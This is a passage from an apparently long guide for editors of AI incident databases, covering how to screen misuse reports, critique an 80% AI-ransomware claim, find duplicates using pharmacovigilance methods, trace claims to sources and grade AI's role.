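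Many cases in AI companies' threat reports fall between these two because the company banned the account before anyone could identify a target. Atherton and McGregor count human operators and organisational workflows as possible parts of an AI system. On that reading, a company's abuse team is arguably a built-in safeguard too, so many publicised cases would not qualify as near harms.

Harm is easiest to establish when a report describes a named victim's loss, but the evidence that AI was involved is often weakest in these cases. The Washington man reportedly paid after a call from his "daughter", so an editor can identify an event, a victim and a sum, but has no proof that software produced the voice. Under the guide, editors should check whether a source has established that AI was used or only suspects it, and a detection tool's output may not be enough to establish it. Whether there is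 any evidence of AI use is a separate question from how strong that evidence must be.

### Incidents, issues and aggregate claims

The guide defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm that has taken place. An AI issue is an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected", such as a newly found weakness in a type of model. The AIID accepts reports of both but keeps them separate. It excludes stories in which AI is only part of the background. For example, if a company's AI programme exposes employees' data because somebody set the file permissions badly, the event is an ordinary data leak.

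The guide excludes aggregate claims, such as "deepfake fraud rose 60%", from the incidents by default because an editor cannot resolve them into identifiable events. As a result, nobody can check whether the events behind the percentage are already in the database, and nobody can correct one that turns out to be false. It is also unclear how to count them. One entry is too few for thousands of attacks, but thousands of entries from one press release would dominate the database, much as two composite narratives dominated the AIID's figures on chatbots and self-harm.

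A large number of victims does not disqualify a claim. The romance scam that prosecutors in Taipei described had more than 20,000 victims, but it was one operation with named defendants, and the guide allows a bounded campaign to count as a single incident. The exclusion is also a presumption that can be overcome. If a vendor publishes the list of cases behind its percentage, each case can be assessed separately using the five questions.

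Drug regulators treat aggregate findings similarly. Depending on local rules, a company may not have to turn the results of a meta-analysis, which pools earlier studies, into individual case reports. If the results contain a new or significant safety finding, the company should include them in its next periodic report to the regulator, but they don't add to the case count.

### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware

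*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, reported that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks (2,272 of 2,811 recorded events, or 80.83%). This is one of the most widely repeated aggregate claims about AI misuse. Two of the paper's four authors were affiliated with the MIT Sloan School of Management. The other two worked for Safe Security, a company that sells AI-based software for measuring cyber risk, and one of them had co-founded it.

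Siegel and colleagues arrived at the figure by labelling eight criminal groups "AI-enabled" and counting every attack by those groups, without checking each attack for traces of AI. They did not define the label. A group could presumably have received it for using a chatbot to edit one ransom note, and all its attacks would then have counted as AI-driven.

The total of 2,811 is also much narrower than it sounds, because it is exactly the sum of the 2024 events in the paper's table of ten groups. Eight are the "AI-enabled" groups, and the other two, Play and Medusa, account for the remaining 539 events. The 80.83% therefore appears to be the eight groups' share of events among ten selected groups, with every other ransomware group left out. Siegel and colleagues called 2,811 the total for 2023 and 2024 together, but the same table gives 5,562 events for those two years. The table's heading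 also describes all ten groups as associated with AI, which would make the share 100%.

Each of the eight groups has a footnote citing a source. For four of the groups, which account for three quarters of the supposedly AI-driven events, the only source is an advisory from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency.

| Group | Events counted | Source in the footnote |
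|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA advisory |
| ALPHV/BlackCat and BlackBasta | 344 | CISA advisories |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks by Akira in 2025 |
| Cactus | 93 | Blog post by the security firm Darktrace on how it detected an infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | Page by the security firm Halcyon on an attack against one company |
| FunkSec | 74 | Article by Check Point Research whose title calls the group "powered by AI" |

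CISA writes such advisories to explain how a group breaks in and how to defend against it. Gooding (2025) reports in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of the cited advisories mentions AI. Gooding wrote for Socket, which has a commercial interest because it sells security software, but anyone can check this claim against the advisories. The Akira source is a forecast for 2025 and can't show what the group did in 2024. FunkSec therefore has the most direct support in the footnotes, and its 74 events are 2.6% of the total.

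Security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said it described almost every major ransomware group as using AI, without evidence. Beaumont, who monitors many of these groups, said the claim was untrue. One of Beaumont's examples was REvil, which, according to the paper, used AI to set its ransom demands. Beaumont replied that CISA had never said so and that REvil was operating before the generative AI boom. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, laughed at the title and then "laughed even harder" on reading the methods, TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported. The paper also presents WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

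The title page lists the authors' affiliations, including their links to the vendor, but readers could easily have taken the paper for independent academic work. Gooding explains that the MIT programme behind it, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, is a consortium that companies pay to join. The paper recommended that companies adopt AI for managing cyber risk, which is what Safe Security sells, and cited the firm's own marketing. Siegel, who directs the programme, had also moderated a panel that included Safe Security, according to a programme meeting summary. None of this proves that the vendor shaped the figure, but it gave the authors little incentive to question a result that suited everyone involved.

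The figure became more definite as it spread, though none of the repetitions added evidence. Siegel and colleagues in one place attributed 80.83% of events to "threat actors utilizing AI", which is a claim about groups. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered the attacks themselves and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, wrote on the website Dataconomy that 80% of attacks "now rely on AI". An earlier TechRadar headline was *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*. A speaker repeated the figure at the programme's own conference, according to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *MIT CAMS AI Cybersecurity Conference Meeting Summary*.

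MIT Sloan took the paper offline at the end of October 2025, within days of the criticism. Siegel responded that the authors were working on an updated version. He said the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it" and that companies can prepare. This is much more modest than the paper's subtitle, *When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, and fits poorly with a figure given to two decimal places.

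Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* also reported that a revision was on the way. Church had covered the research on the school's website in *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. According to an editor's note now on the site, the school has removed references to the paper while it "is being updated". The note was still there in May 2026, and no revised version seems to have appeared since.

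### Applying the five questions to the paper

The claim fails on the first question, because the paper doesn't identify the individual attacks it counts. The closest thing to a specific event in the footnotes is DragonForce's attack on EvoEvents Limited. An editor could follow that up as a possible incident, but would still need evidence that AI played a part.

The claim also fails on the second question. Siegel and colleagues mention ChatGPT and Claude as tools criminals use in general, but don't establish which system, if any, a group used in any of the 2,272 attacks. On the third, a label attached to a whole group cannot show that a particular attack would have gone differently without AI. The claim is strongest on harm, since ransomware does real damage, though the guide also calls for an affected party. The evidence is inadequate because most of the cited sources do not support the label.

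An editor could have reached this verdict in September 2025, before any expert objected, because answering the first question requires no knowledge of ransomware and no opinion about Safe Security's motives. The paper could at most have supported an issue, namely that ransomware groups may be adopting AI.

AI-assisted extortion is real. Uren (2026) reports in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* that by July 2026 a data extortion group called FulcrumSec was using AI to gain leverage over its victims in ransom negotiations. A report like this identifies a group and a particular use of AI, so it gives an editor a far better starting point than a percentage does. An editor who rejects the 80% figure still doesn't know how common such cases are.

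### True reports that fail the screen

A strict screen also keeps out true reports. Suppose a hospital's head of security shows an editor chat logs recovered from an intruder's server. The logs show a language model writing the tool that later shut down the hospital's appointment system. The police have asked the hospital to say nothing in public. The report easily passes the first four questions and may have better evidence than most entries in the database. But the AIID needs a publicly accessible source to establish an incident, and this report has none.

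The reports excluded by a rule that requires public sources are unlikely to be a random sample. Victims of voice-cloning scams often talk to local newspapers, whereas companies, hospitals and intelligence agencies have lawyers who advise silence. The rule therefore probably biases the database towards consumer fraud and away from attacks on institutions. Nobody can say by how much, because there is no public record of the rejected reports.

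The drug industry has worried about the same trade-off. Its European trade association, EFPIA (2016), warned that draft rules for deciding when a patient or reporter is identifiable had become so strict that more cases would count as invalid. EFPIA was an interested party, since its members would have had to chase the missing details, and it gave no measurement to support its forecast. But its logic is sound, because each extra requirement removes some true cases along with the false ones.

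Drug companies can soften the effect by keeping incomplete cases. Under one contract definition, Law Insider's *Invalid Case definition*, a report without all four elements still goes into the safety database if it contains at least a suspected drug and a suspected event. Analysts can then use it to look for signals. One contract clause is weak evidence of industry practice, but the arrangement is easy to copy.

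### A holding category

Atherton and McGregor's guide has no equivalent category for confidential reports. An incident database could create one and keep it separate from incidents and issues. The hospital's entry might look like this:

| What to record | Entry for the hospital |
|---|---|
| The claim, in one sentence | A language model wrote the tool that shut down a hospital's appointment system |
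| Date, country and sector | March 2026, Germany, health care |
| Unmet question, and why | Adequate evidence: no public source, at the request of the police |
| What the editor has seen | Eleven pages of chat logs, on a shared screen, with no copy kept |
| Who reported it, and their stake | Head of security, known to two editors; the hospital may face claims from patients |
| Who else holds evidence | The police and the AI company |
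| What may be published, and when | Nothing until charges are filed |
| What would move it to the incidents | An indictment, a regulator's notice or a statement by the hospital |
| Next review and expiry | Review every six months; delete after three years |

The line on what the editor has seen matters most. Reading the hospital's logs is very different from being told that they exist, and after a year nobody will remember which the editor did. The date and sector let a later editor recognise the same attack if it becomes public and avoid counting it twice in the database.

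A holding category also carries risks, because a vendor could submit an unsupported claim and then advertise that the database has it "on file". The minimum for entry should therefore match the drug contract's, with a suspected AI system and a specific suspected event. A claim would not qualify if the vendor refused to describe at least one event to an editor in confidence, even if the vendor had good reasons for secrecy. The 80% figure would have qualified only if its authors had shared their list of attacks and their reasons for thinking AI was involved.

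Plaintiffs' lawyers may also try to obtain the file, so editors should record as little as they need and warn reporters in advance that the database cannot promise complete secrecy. Held reports should stay out of every incident count. The database could still publish how many reports it holds and which question each one failed, which would give readers a rough idea of what the public record is missing.

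## Finding duplicates and repeated sources

If a report that passes the screen describes an event already in the database, an editor should merge the two so that the event is counted only once. The editor should also check separately whether several reports rely on a single source, because repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The bank, the vendor and the newspaper all reported the call from the father's supposed daughter, so an editor needs to check for both duplicates and repeated sources. The editor should record one incident with three reports attached, but should not count the reports as three independent pieces of evidence that software produced the voice. The vendor and the newspaper learned of the call from the bank, and the bank knew only what the father told its clerk.

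### How drug databases find duplicates

Suppose the woman with blistered skin and her doctor both write to the regulator, and the doctor also tells the manufacturer, which must pass the report on. The regulator then has three reports about one patient. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* describes how reports reach the FDA's database by routes like these. It also found that duplicates often disagreed on details that would help an analyst identify the case.

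The simplest way to find duplicates is to match case numbers. An update to an earlier report normally carries the same number, so an analyst can keep the latest version and delete the rest. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, a study of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, removed 3,363,487 of 21,645,384 FDA records this way, or about 16%. The method misses duplicates that have different numbers, such as the reports from the woman and her doctor.

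The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden uses a program called vigiMatch to find duplicate reports. The centre runs VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, which held 44 million reports from 160 countries in January 2026. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), all of whom work for the centre, describe the latest version of vigiMatch in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*.

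The program compares reports in pairs and scores each detail by how much more likely it is if both reports describe the same patient than if they are unrelated. As a simplified example, suppose a share *p* of all reports names a certain drug. If two reports describe the same patient, the chance that both name the drug is about *p*, because the second report will nearly always repeat the first. If they are unrelated, the chance is *p* × *p*. Dividing the first chance by the second gives about 1/*p*.

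A match on a drug therefore has a ratio of 10 if the drug appears in one report in ten, and 10,000 if it appears in one report in 10,000. The program can convert these ratios to points by taking their base-10 logarithms, which gives 1 and 4, and add these to the points for other details.

The program subtracts points when two reports disagree on a detail. It subtracts more for details that seldom differ between true duplicates, so two different drugs count more heavily against a match than two different descriptions of a symptom. A missing detail scores zero. The new version also searches the free text for dates. It treats a shared case number only as a clue, because a preliminary check suggested that only about 76% of the pairs linked by such numbers were true duplicates. If the weighted total passes a threshold, the program flags the pair.

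Many flagged pairs are false alarms. A doctor at the centre reviewed 100 pairs of drug reports flagged by the new version and judged 54 to be true duplicates, compared with 41 out of 100 for the old version. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's user guide, *Deduplication through vigiMatch*, therefore calls flagged pairs "suspected duplicates". The new version also misses some duplicates. On several sets of known duplicates, it found between 40% and 86% of the drug pairs. According to *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*, people review the pairs that software cannot settle. An AI incident database is small enough for an editor to review every flagged pair.

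### Three AI reports, scored

An editor can apply the same reasoning with pencil and paper. In this invented example, three reports of fraud arrive in the same spring.

| | Police notice | Vendor's blog post | Newspaper story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 4 March | Early March | 4 March |
| Victim | Shipping firm in Rotterdam | Dutch logistics company | Shipping firm in Antwerp |
| Actor | Unknown | "Copper Lark", the vendor's own name | Unknown |
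| Method | Cloned voice of the chief executive | Fake audio of a senior manager | Cloned voice of the chief executive |
| Amount | €183,400 | €183,400 | €20,000 |

By their scores, the police notice and the newspaper story are not the most alike, even though they share a date, a type of victim and a method, described in almost the same words.

| Detail | Police and vendor | Police and newspaper | Vendor and newspaper |
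|---|---|---|---|
| Date | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Victim | +2 | −3 | −3 |
| Actor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Method | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Amount | +4 | −2 | −2 |
| **Total** | **+8** | **−2** | **−3** |

The method gets only 1 point because perhaps one fraud report in ten involves someone impersonating a boss. The sum of €183,400 gets 4 because hardly any other fraud will have involved exactly that amount. The actor gets 0 throughout because two of the reports don't name one. These figures are rough guesses, but the totals are so far apart that better guesses would not change the result.

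The rarer duplicates are, the more points a pair needs. If one pair in 10,000 describes the same event, a pair needs 4 points to reach even odds of being a duplicate. A total of 8 leaves little doubt, while a total of 4 or 5 is a reason to check with the police in Rotterdam.

A loss reported as "more than $200,000" may be the same sum that another report gives in a different currency, so an editor should count it as a weak match rather than a mismatch. When the method is imitating a chief executive, the victim is an organisation, so an editor who gives full points for both the method and the type of victim counts the same fact twice.

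Software can help with the search. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a system that compares the meaning of each new report with existing AIID incidents and suggests which incident it might belong to. Someone must still decide what counts as the same event.

### Same event, variant or campaign

A duplicate report of a drug reaction is fairly easy to define because the reaction happens to one patient at one time. Misuse has less clear boundaries, since one gang may send thousands of messages over several months. Atherton and McGregor give AIID editors rules for four situations. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

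| Relationship | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same incident | The report concerns the same event, even if it adds victims, a lawsuit or a fine | A court convicts the man behind a cloned-voice call that is already in the database |
| Variant | A different event involves the same AI system, similar causes and similar harm | The same voice-cloning product fools a second family |
| Related incident | Two events share something important, such as an actor or method, but fail the test for a variant | Two families receive similar calls, and nobody knows which software the callers used |
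| Campaign with constituent events | A bounded operation has one record, and an event within it has another | A romance scam has a record, and so does one victim whose losses a court has documented |

Misuse incidents will seldom qualify as true variants, because victims rarely know which product an attacker used. If the system used in either event is unknown, the guide recommends linking the two as related incidents.

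Editors should create a constituent event only if it has something of its own that people would want to look up, such as a date, a victim or an official response, and not for every post or payment. For example, the AIID has broad entries on Russian disinformation that uses AI, and a separate entry for a deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Zelenska case had enough reporting of its own to justify a separate entry. It adds that journalists sometimes merge incidents into a larger narrative and leave out the details an editor would need to separate them.

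The campaign rule makes records easier to find but harder to count. If the Taipei romance scam had one entry and three of its victims had their own, the database would hold four entries for what is either one operation or more than 20,000 frauds. An analyst has to count either operations or individual frauds, and leave out the entries for the other.

### The four-day window

According to the OECD, the AIM adds new articles to an event for four days after the event, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. As a second check, software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model decides whether any of them belong with the new one. If that check fails, a gang whose members are arrested in March, charged in June and convicted in November will have three entries.

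Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases involving chatbots and self-harm. They downloaded the AIM's entries on American cases that involved chatbots or generated content and had led to death, injury or psychological harm. A language model identified 77 entries for 2025 that fitted their definition. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite narratives, three individual cases remained. For 2024, eight entries came down to one. The human-edited AIID had only 12 entries for 2025, but six of them were individual cases.

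The lesson from these cases also applies to misuse, though the cases themselves are not misuse, because articles about fraud go through the same window and filters. News outlets also report on a fraud again with each arrest, trial and sentence.

However, the ratio of 77 to three can't be used to estimate the number of incidents from other entry counts. The lawsuits over these deaths probably kept them in the news for unusually long, whereas a phishing attack that one newspaper covers once will have at most one entry. The 74 discarded entries also included general articles about chatbots as well as duplicates.

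### Merging too much

An editor who merges more freely after seeing 77 entries for three cases risks deleting reports of separate cases. The old version of vigiMatch wrongly flagged such reports as duplicates because it measured how rare a drug was worldwide. A drug that is rare worldwide may be common in a country where a public health programme gives it to thousands of similar people. Deleting the suspected duplicates would have removed 5,679 of one African country's 19,042 reports. A doctor checked 15 suspected pairs from that country and 15 from another African country, and none was a true duplicate.

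Barrett and colleagues corrected this by using each country's own frequencies. The new version would have removed only 286 reports in the first country. Of the 15 pairs checked in each country, 6 were true duplicates in the first and 13 in the second. The samples are small, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

Separate reports of AI misuse can also look like duplicates. Calls in the cloned voice of a grandchild may be uncommon worldwide but very common in a town where a gang spends a week phoning pensioners. Twenty different victims there could report the same method, the same week and similar losses. An editor should therefore judge how rare a detail is among reports from the same place and time.

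In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the AIID, the AIM and a third database, AIAAIC, into 9,001 incidents. Their software first grouped records with similar wording that were no more than 45 days apart, and a language model then decided which ones described the same incident. They instructed the model to keep records separate when unsure, because a missed merge only leaves a duplicate, whereas "a wrong merge erases an incident". They merged two records from the human-edited databases only if at least two of three separate runs agreed.

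Treating doubtful pairs as separate reports is a sensible default, but it leaves the count too high. Editors could mark these pairs as possible duplicates and publish two totals, for example 45 frauds if all the reports are distinct and 41 if every suspected duplicate is in fact a duplicate.

A round-up article that mentions two unrelated frauds can also cause an editor to merge them into one record by mistake, because it resembles the reports on both. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre guards against this by grouping reports only when every pair in the group matches. An editor who follows the same rule will keep the two frauds apart, because the reports on one do not match the reports on the other.

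### Different names for the same hackers

Each security company has its own system for naming the hacking groups it tracks, so two reports of the same operation may have no names in common.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes a case study of a Russian espionage actor that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 (short for "Generative Threat Group"). This is an internal label, so an editor who searches for it is unlikely to find earlier reports from other companies. But the case study contains two leads. Anthropic writes that its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic also notes that Microsoft had already described one of the actor's methods under the name CaptiveCrunch.

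The attackers took control of hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to fake login pages or fake software updates. Microsoft (2026) attributes the campaign to Storm-2945, which it considers a sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard. Good Morning America's news story *Microsoft warns hackers are targeting hotel Wi-Fi networks* (2026) gives two more names for Midnight Blizzard.

| Name | Where it appears | What it refers to |
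|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Anthropic | An actor that used Anthropic's model Claude |
| Storm-2945 | Microsoft | The group behind the hotel campaign |
| Midnight Blizzard | Both companies' reports | The larger Russian group |
| APT29, Cozy Bear | Good Morning America | Other names for Midnight Blizzard |
| CaptiveCrunch | Both companies' reports | The hotel campaign |

The malicious programs' names also differ. Microsoft calls the main one CornFlake, which is not on Anthropic's list. But CornFlake disguises itself on a victim's computer as "Cloud Sync Service", and Anthropic lists a program called CloudSyncSvc. A near match on such an unusual name is much better evidence than both reports being about Russian hackers. The two are probably the same program or close relatives, though neither company says so.

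Still, these names are not all interchangeable. Storm-2945 is only part of Midnight Blizzard, and Microsoft tracks another part as Storm-2372. GTG-20006 also had targets other than hotel guests. Anthropic reports, for instance, that the actor broke into a North African government technology authority and stole more than 300,000 national identity records. Under the AIID's rules, the hotel campaign and this theft would be separate incidents, which an editor could link because they share an actor.

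The safest way to record an alias is to note who made the connection and how firmly, as in "Anthropic: consistent with Midnight Blizzard, September 2026". Merging the two actors' entries would be riskier. Atherton and McGregor warn that editors can't reverse a merge like this through the AIID's ordinary interface.

### Tracing a claim to its first source

Once an editor has matched the names and linked several reports to the hotel campaign, the editor needs to find out how many sources those reports rest on. Tracing one claim at a time helps, because different parts of an article often come from different sources.

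1. Write the claim in one sentence, such as "attackers hijacked hotel Wi-Fi to steal guests' login details".
2. In each report, look for the basis of that claim. It may be the author's own observation, a link or a phrase such as "according to".
3. Open the document cited and check that it contains the claim. Several of those cited for the 80% ransomware figure did not.
4. Repeat this until you reach someone who had their own access to the evidence, or until the trail ends.
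5. Draw an arrow from each report to the one it relies on. Draw a dotted line between investigators who worked together.
6. Count the sources that had their own access to the evidence.

Some reports copy from others without citing them. A shared mistake, oddly precise figure or anonymous expert suggests a common source. In the invented example, the vendor's figure of €183,400 might come from its own investigation or from the police notice. An editor should assume the figure came from the police until the vendor shows some evidence of its own.

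In the hotel campaign, the security firm ReliaQuest reported the hijacking first, on 23 July 2026. Three days later, *Hackers Hijack Hotel Wi-Fi to Steal Microsoft 365 Credentials* (Paganini, 2026) covered ReliaQuest's findings. Microsoft published its own findings on 31 July.

| Report | Its own evidence of the hijacking | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| ReliaQuest, 23 July | Its investigation of the Wi-Fi attacks | – |
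| Paganini, 26 July | None evident | ReliaQuest |
| Microsoft, 31 July | Redirected traffic and malicious programs | ReliaQuest, for part of the phishing; help from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Good Morning America, 3 August | None evident | Microsoft |
| Anthropic, September | The actor's use of Claude | Microsoft, for the campaign's name |

Three of the five reports contain their own evidence, which is good support for the claim, although they are not fully independent. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their "collaboration and support" during its investigation, without explaining what they contributed. The news stories don't make the claim more likely to be true, though they may have helped travellers protect themselves.

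The claim that AI helped the attackers is less well supported. Microsoft wrote that AI supported a significant portion of the operations. Its most specific evidence is the consistent style and detailed comments in one program's code, which it took as a sign that the author "might have" used AI to write it. Anthropic could see the actor's use of Claude directly. Microsoft may have had further evidence that it chose not to publish, or it may have relied on what Anthropic told it. An editor should therefore draw one firm source for this claim and put a question mark beside the other. The claim matters because the hotel campaign belongs in the database only if the attackers used AI.

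### Why the number of articles means little

The AIID lists the articles attached to each incident, and readers may take a long list as a sign that an event was important or that its facts are well established. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) gives a count of 4,743 reports for the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025, an average of about five per incident, with a range of one to 58.

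Fifty-eight articles may all repeat one press release and so be weaker evidence than a single court judgment based on seized computers and sworn testimony. A list may also be long because the company is famous or the trial was long. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to avoid rewrites that add no reporting and to prefer a variety of sources to copies of the same article, so an editor who follows this advice closely will attach fewer articles than one who does not.

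The number of articles about an incident also doesn't measure its harm. The hijacking of hotel Wi-Fi was covered on American breakfast television, while the theft of more than 300,000 North African identity records takes up one paragraph in Anthropic's report. To make its entries more informative, a database could list the sources that had their own access to the evidence for each main claim. For the hotel campaign, these would be ReliaQuest, Microsoft and Anthropic, with a note that Microsoft and Anthropic had worked together.

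## Checking each part of a claim

Most misuse reports combine six claims, and each needs its own evidence and verdict. In the hotel Wi-Fi campaign, the hijacking is well supported but the claim about AI is weaker, so a single verdict would be too harsh on the first or too generous to the second.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would only suggest it | Who could supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
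| An event occurred | Phone or bank records, system logs, a court's finding | One person's account, a boast on a criminal forum | Victims, banks, police, courts |
| AI was used | Prompts and outputs that match the event, malicious software that calls a model | Style, odd code comments, a detector's score | AI companies, police with a seized computer, analysts with a malware sample |
| A named model was used | Account records, or code that calls that model | A victim's guess, the model's popularity | The same parties |
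| AI made a difference | A comparison of the same attackers with and without it | Speed, scale, fluent language | Investigators who followed the group for months, the attackers' own messages |
| A named actor did it | Seized devices, traced payments, a confession that a court has tested | Language, working hours, a familiar method | Police, courts, a second investigator |
| The stated harm followed | Bank statements, medical records, an insurer's assessment | The attacker's figure, an estimate in a press release | Victims, insurers, regulators |

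An account that depends on six claims can be doubtful even if each claim is fairly safe. If each has a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

If the attackers used no AI, the claims about the model and about AI's effect are also false, but the claims about the event, the culprit and the loss can still be true. In the father's case, phone records could confirm the call, and his daughter could confirm that she never made it. That would prove an impersonation but not a cloned voice, because a human mimic on a bad line can also fool a frightened parent.

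One party seldom holds all the evidence. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife. Air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports in the American aviation regulator's database and added information to another 7% that others had also reported. An insurer or police force may likewise have evidence missing from someone else's initial report of AI misuse.

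### Evidence that AI was used

The best technical evidence is malicious software that contains instructions for a language model and sends them when it runs. Anyone with a copy can look for the instructions, so a second analyst can check the first analyst's finding. ESET's (2025) threat report for the second half of that year lists four such programs. For other attacks, the firm had only hints of AI use. Some web pages in an investment scam had unusual symbols in their code comments, and decoy documents aimed at organisations in Poland and Lithuania relied heavily on phrasing people rarely use.

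A deepfake detector's score is also only a hint, so Atherton and McGregor caution against relying on it alone. Suppose, for example, that a detector catches 90% of cloned voices and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If 100 of 1,000 recordings are clones, it flags 90 clones and 45 genuine recordings, so a third of its alarms are false.

An editor can still record the result, as long as the entry attributes it to whoever ran the test. The guide suggests the title wording "Video Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated". It reserves the term "voice cloning" for cases where a source establishes that the audio imitated a particular person. Stronger evidence would be the voice-cloning company's record of generating the audio, or the fraudster's computer with both the fake audio and the software that made it.

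### Evidence of uplift and of who did it

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieved with AI than the same attacker would have achieved without it. Proof that somebody used AI doesn't establish uplift. QuietVault, one of the four programs on ESET's list, steals developers' login tokens and uses AI tools on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. Attackers have used it against real victims, so the event and the use of AI are well supported. But the program would apparently have stolen the tokens anyway. To measure the uplift, an investigator would need to know which secrets only the AI search found.

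Attribution to a named group has its own degree of confidence, which people tend to leave out when they repeat the claim. Ukraine's computer emergency response team linked attacks with another of the programs, PromptSteal, to a Russia-aligned group with "medium confidence", according to ESET. An editor who omits those two words makes a stronger claim than the investigators did. Atherton and McGregor add that an account's origin, language or choice of themes doesn't by itself establish that a state controls it.

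### How drug safety judges cause

Drug regulators face the same problem with the woman's blisters. The tablet and the blisters are both real, but the tablet may not have caused the blisters. Many assessors use the WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which has six categories.

| Category | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, no disease or other drug can explain the event, it eases plausibly after the patient stops the drug, and it is a specific, recognised kind of reaction. If necessary, it has also returned when the patient took the drug again |
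| Probable | The timing is reasonable, another cause is unlikely, and the event eases after the patient stops the drug |
| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and there is another plausible explanation |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data or is still examining it |
| Unassessable | The information is incomplete or contradictory, and nobody can supplement it |

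Specialists call stopping the drug "dechallenge" and giving it again "rechallenge". If the symptoms return on rechallenge, that is strong evidence that the drug caused them, but no responsible doctor would give the woman the tablet again just to find out.

The pharmacologist Claudio Naranjo and colleagues published a more mechanical method in 1981. The assessor answers ten questions and adds up the points, counting each "don't know" as zero. The right-hand column shows the scores for the woman's case, assuming that her blisters healed after she stopped the tablet and that her doctor ruled out other causes.

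| Question | Yes | No | The woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve after the patient stopped, or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | +2 |
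| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Did a test find the drug at a toxic level? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Was it worse at a higher dose, or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has the patient reacted this way to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **6** |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The tablet is therefore a probable cause. If the doctor discovers an infection that could also cause blisters, the fifth answer changes from +2 to −1, and the total drops to 3, which makes the tablet only a possible cause.

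The score's main benefit is consistency. When two physicians and four pharmacists judged 63 cases without it, they agreed in 38% to 63% of cases. With the score, agreement rose to between 83% and 92%. The assessors could still agree on a wrong answer, for example if all six overlooked the same infection.

### A scale for AI's role

The scale below is this reference's own proposal, and neither of the two large AI databases uses it. It adapts the WHO-UMC categories, but an editor grades the use of AI and the effect of that use separately.

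| Grade | AI was used | AI made a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Established | A direct record ties AI to this event, and someone other than the reporter has examined it | The harm required a step that this attacker could not manage without AI, and the evidence rules out other explanations |
| Probable | A direct record ties AI to this event, but only the reporter has examined it | AI performed a step that the harm required, and the attacker had no other evident way to do it |
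| Possible | There are signs of AI, but a person could have produced them | AI helped, but the attacker could plausibly have managed without it |
| Unlikely | An ordinary explanation fits the evidence better | The attacker did the same before having AI, or never used its output |
| Awaiting evidence | Somebody is due to release evidence, such as a court file | The same |
| Cannot be assessed | The evidence is missing or contradictory, and nobody can obtain more | The same |

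The grade for difference can't be higher than the grade for use. A record that only an AI company has seen can be graded no higher than "probable", however careful the company is.

For the father's call, both the use of AI and the difference it made are "possible". For the hotel campaign, the use of AI is "probable", because Anthropic's direct record is stronger than Microsoft's evidence from style. The difference it made is "possible". For the fake £154 million takeover bid, the use of ChatGPT is "established" because there was a conviction. The difference it made is again only "possible", because forgers produced convincing documents long before chatbots existed.

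A case with a low grade for difference may still qualify for the AIID, because forging documents by hand arguably doesn't cause the harm in "much the same way" as forging them with AI.

The scale has no points because nobody has a set of misuse cases with known answers to test the weights on. Giving a point for earlier reports, as Naranjo's first question does, would also be harmful, because the claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware would have raised the score of every later ransomware case.

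AIID researchers have tried something similar for the technical causes of AI failures. Paeth and colleagues describe labels that separate what is known about a cause from what is only likely or potential. By 2024, annotators had classified 188 incidents with these labels.

### When a company bans the attacker's account

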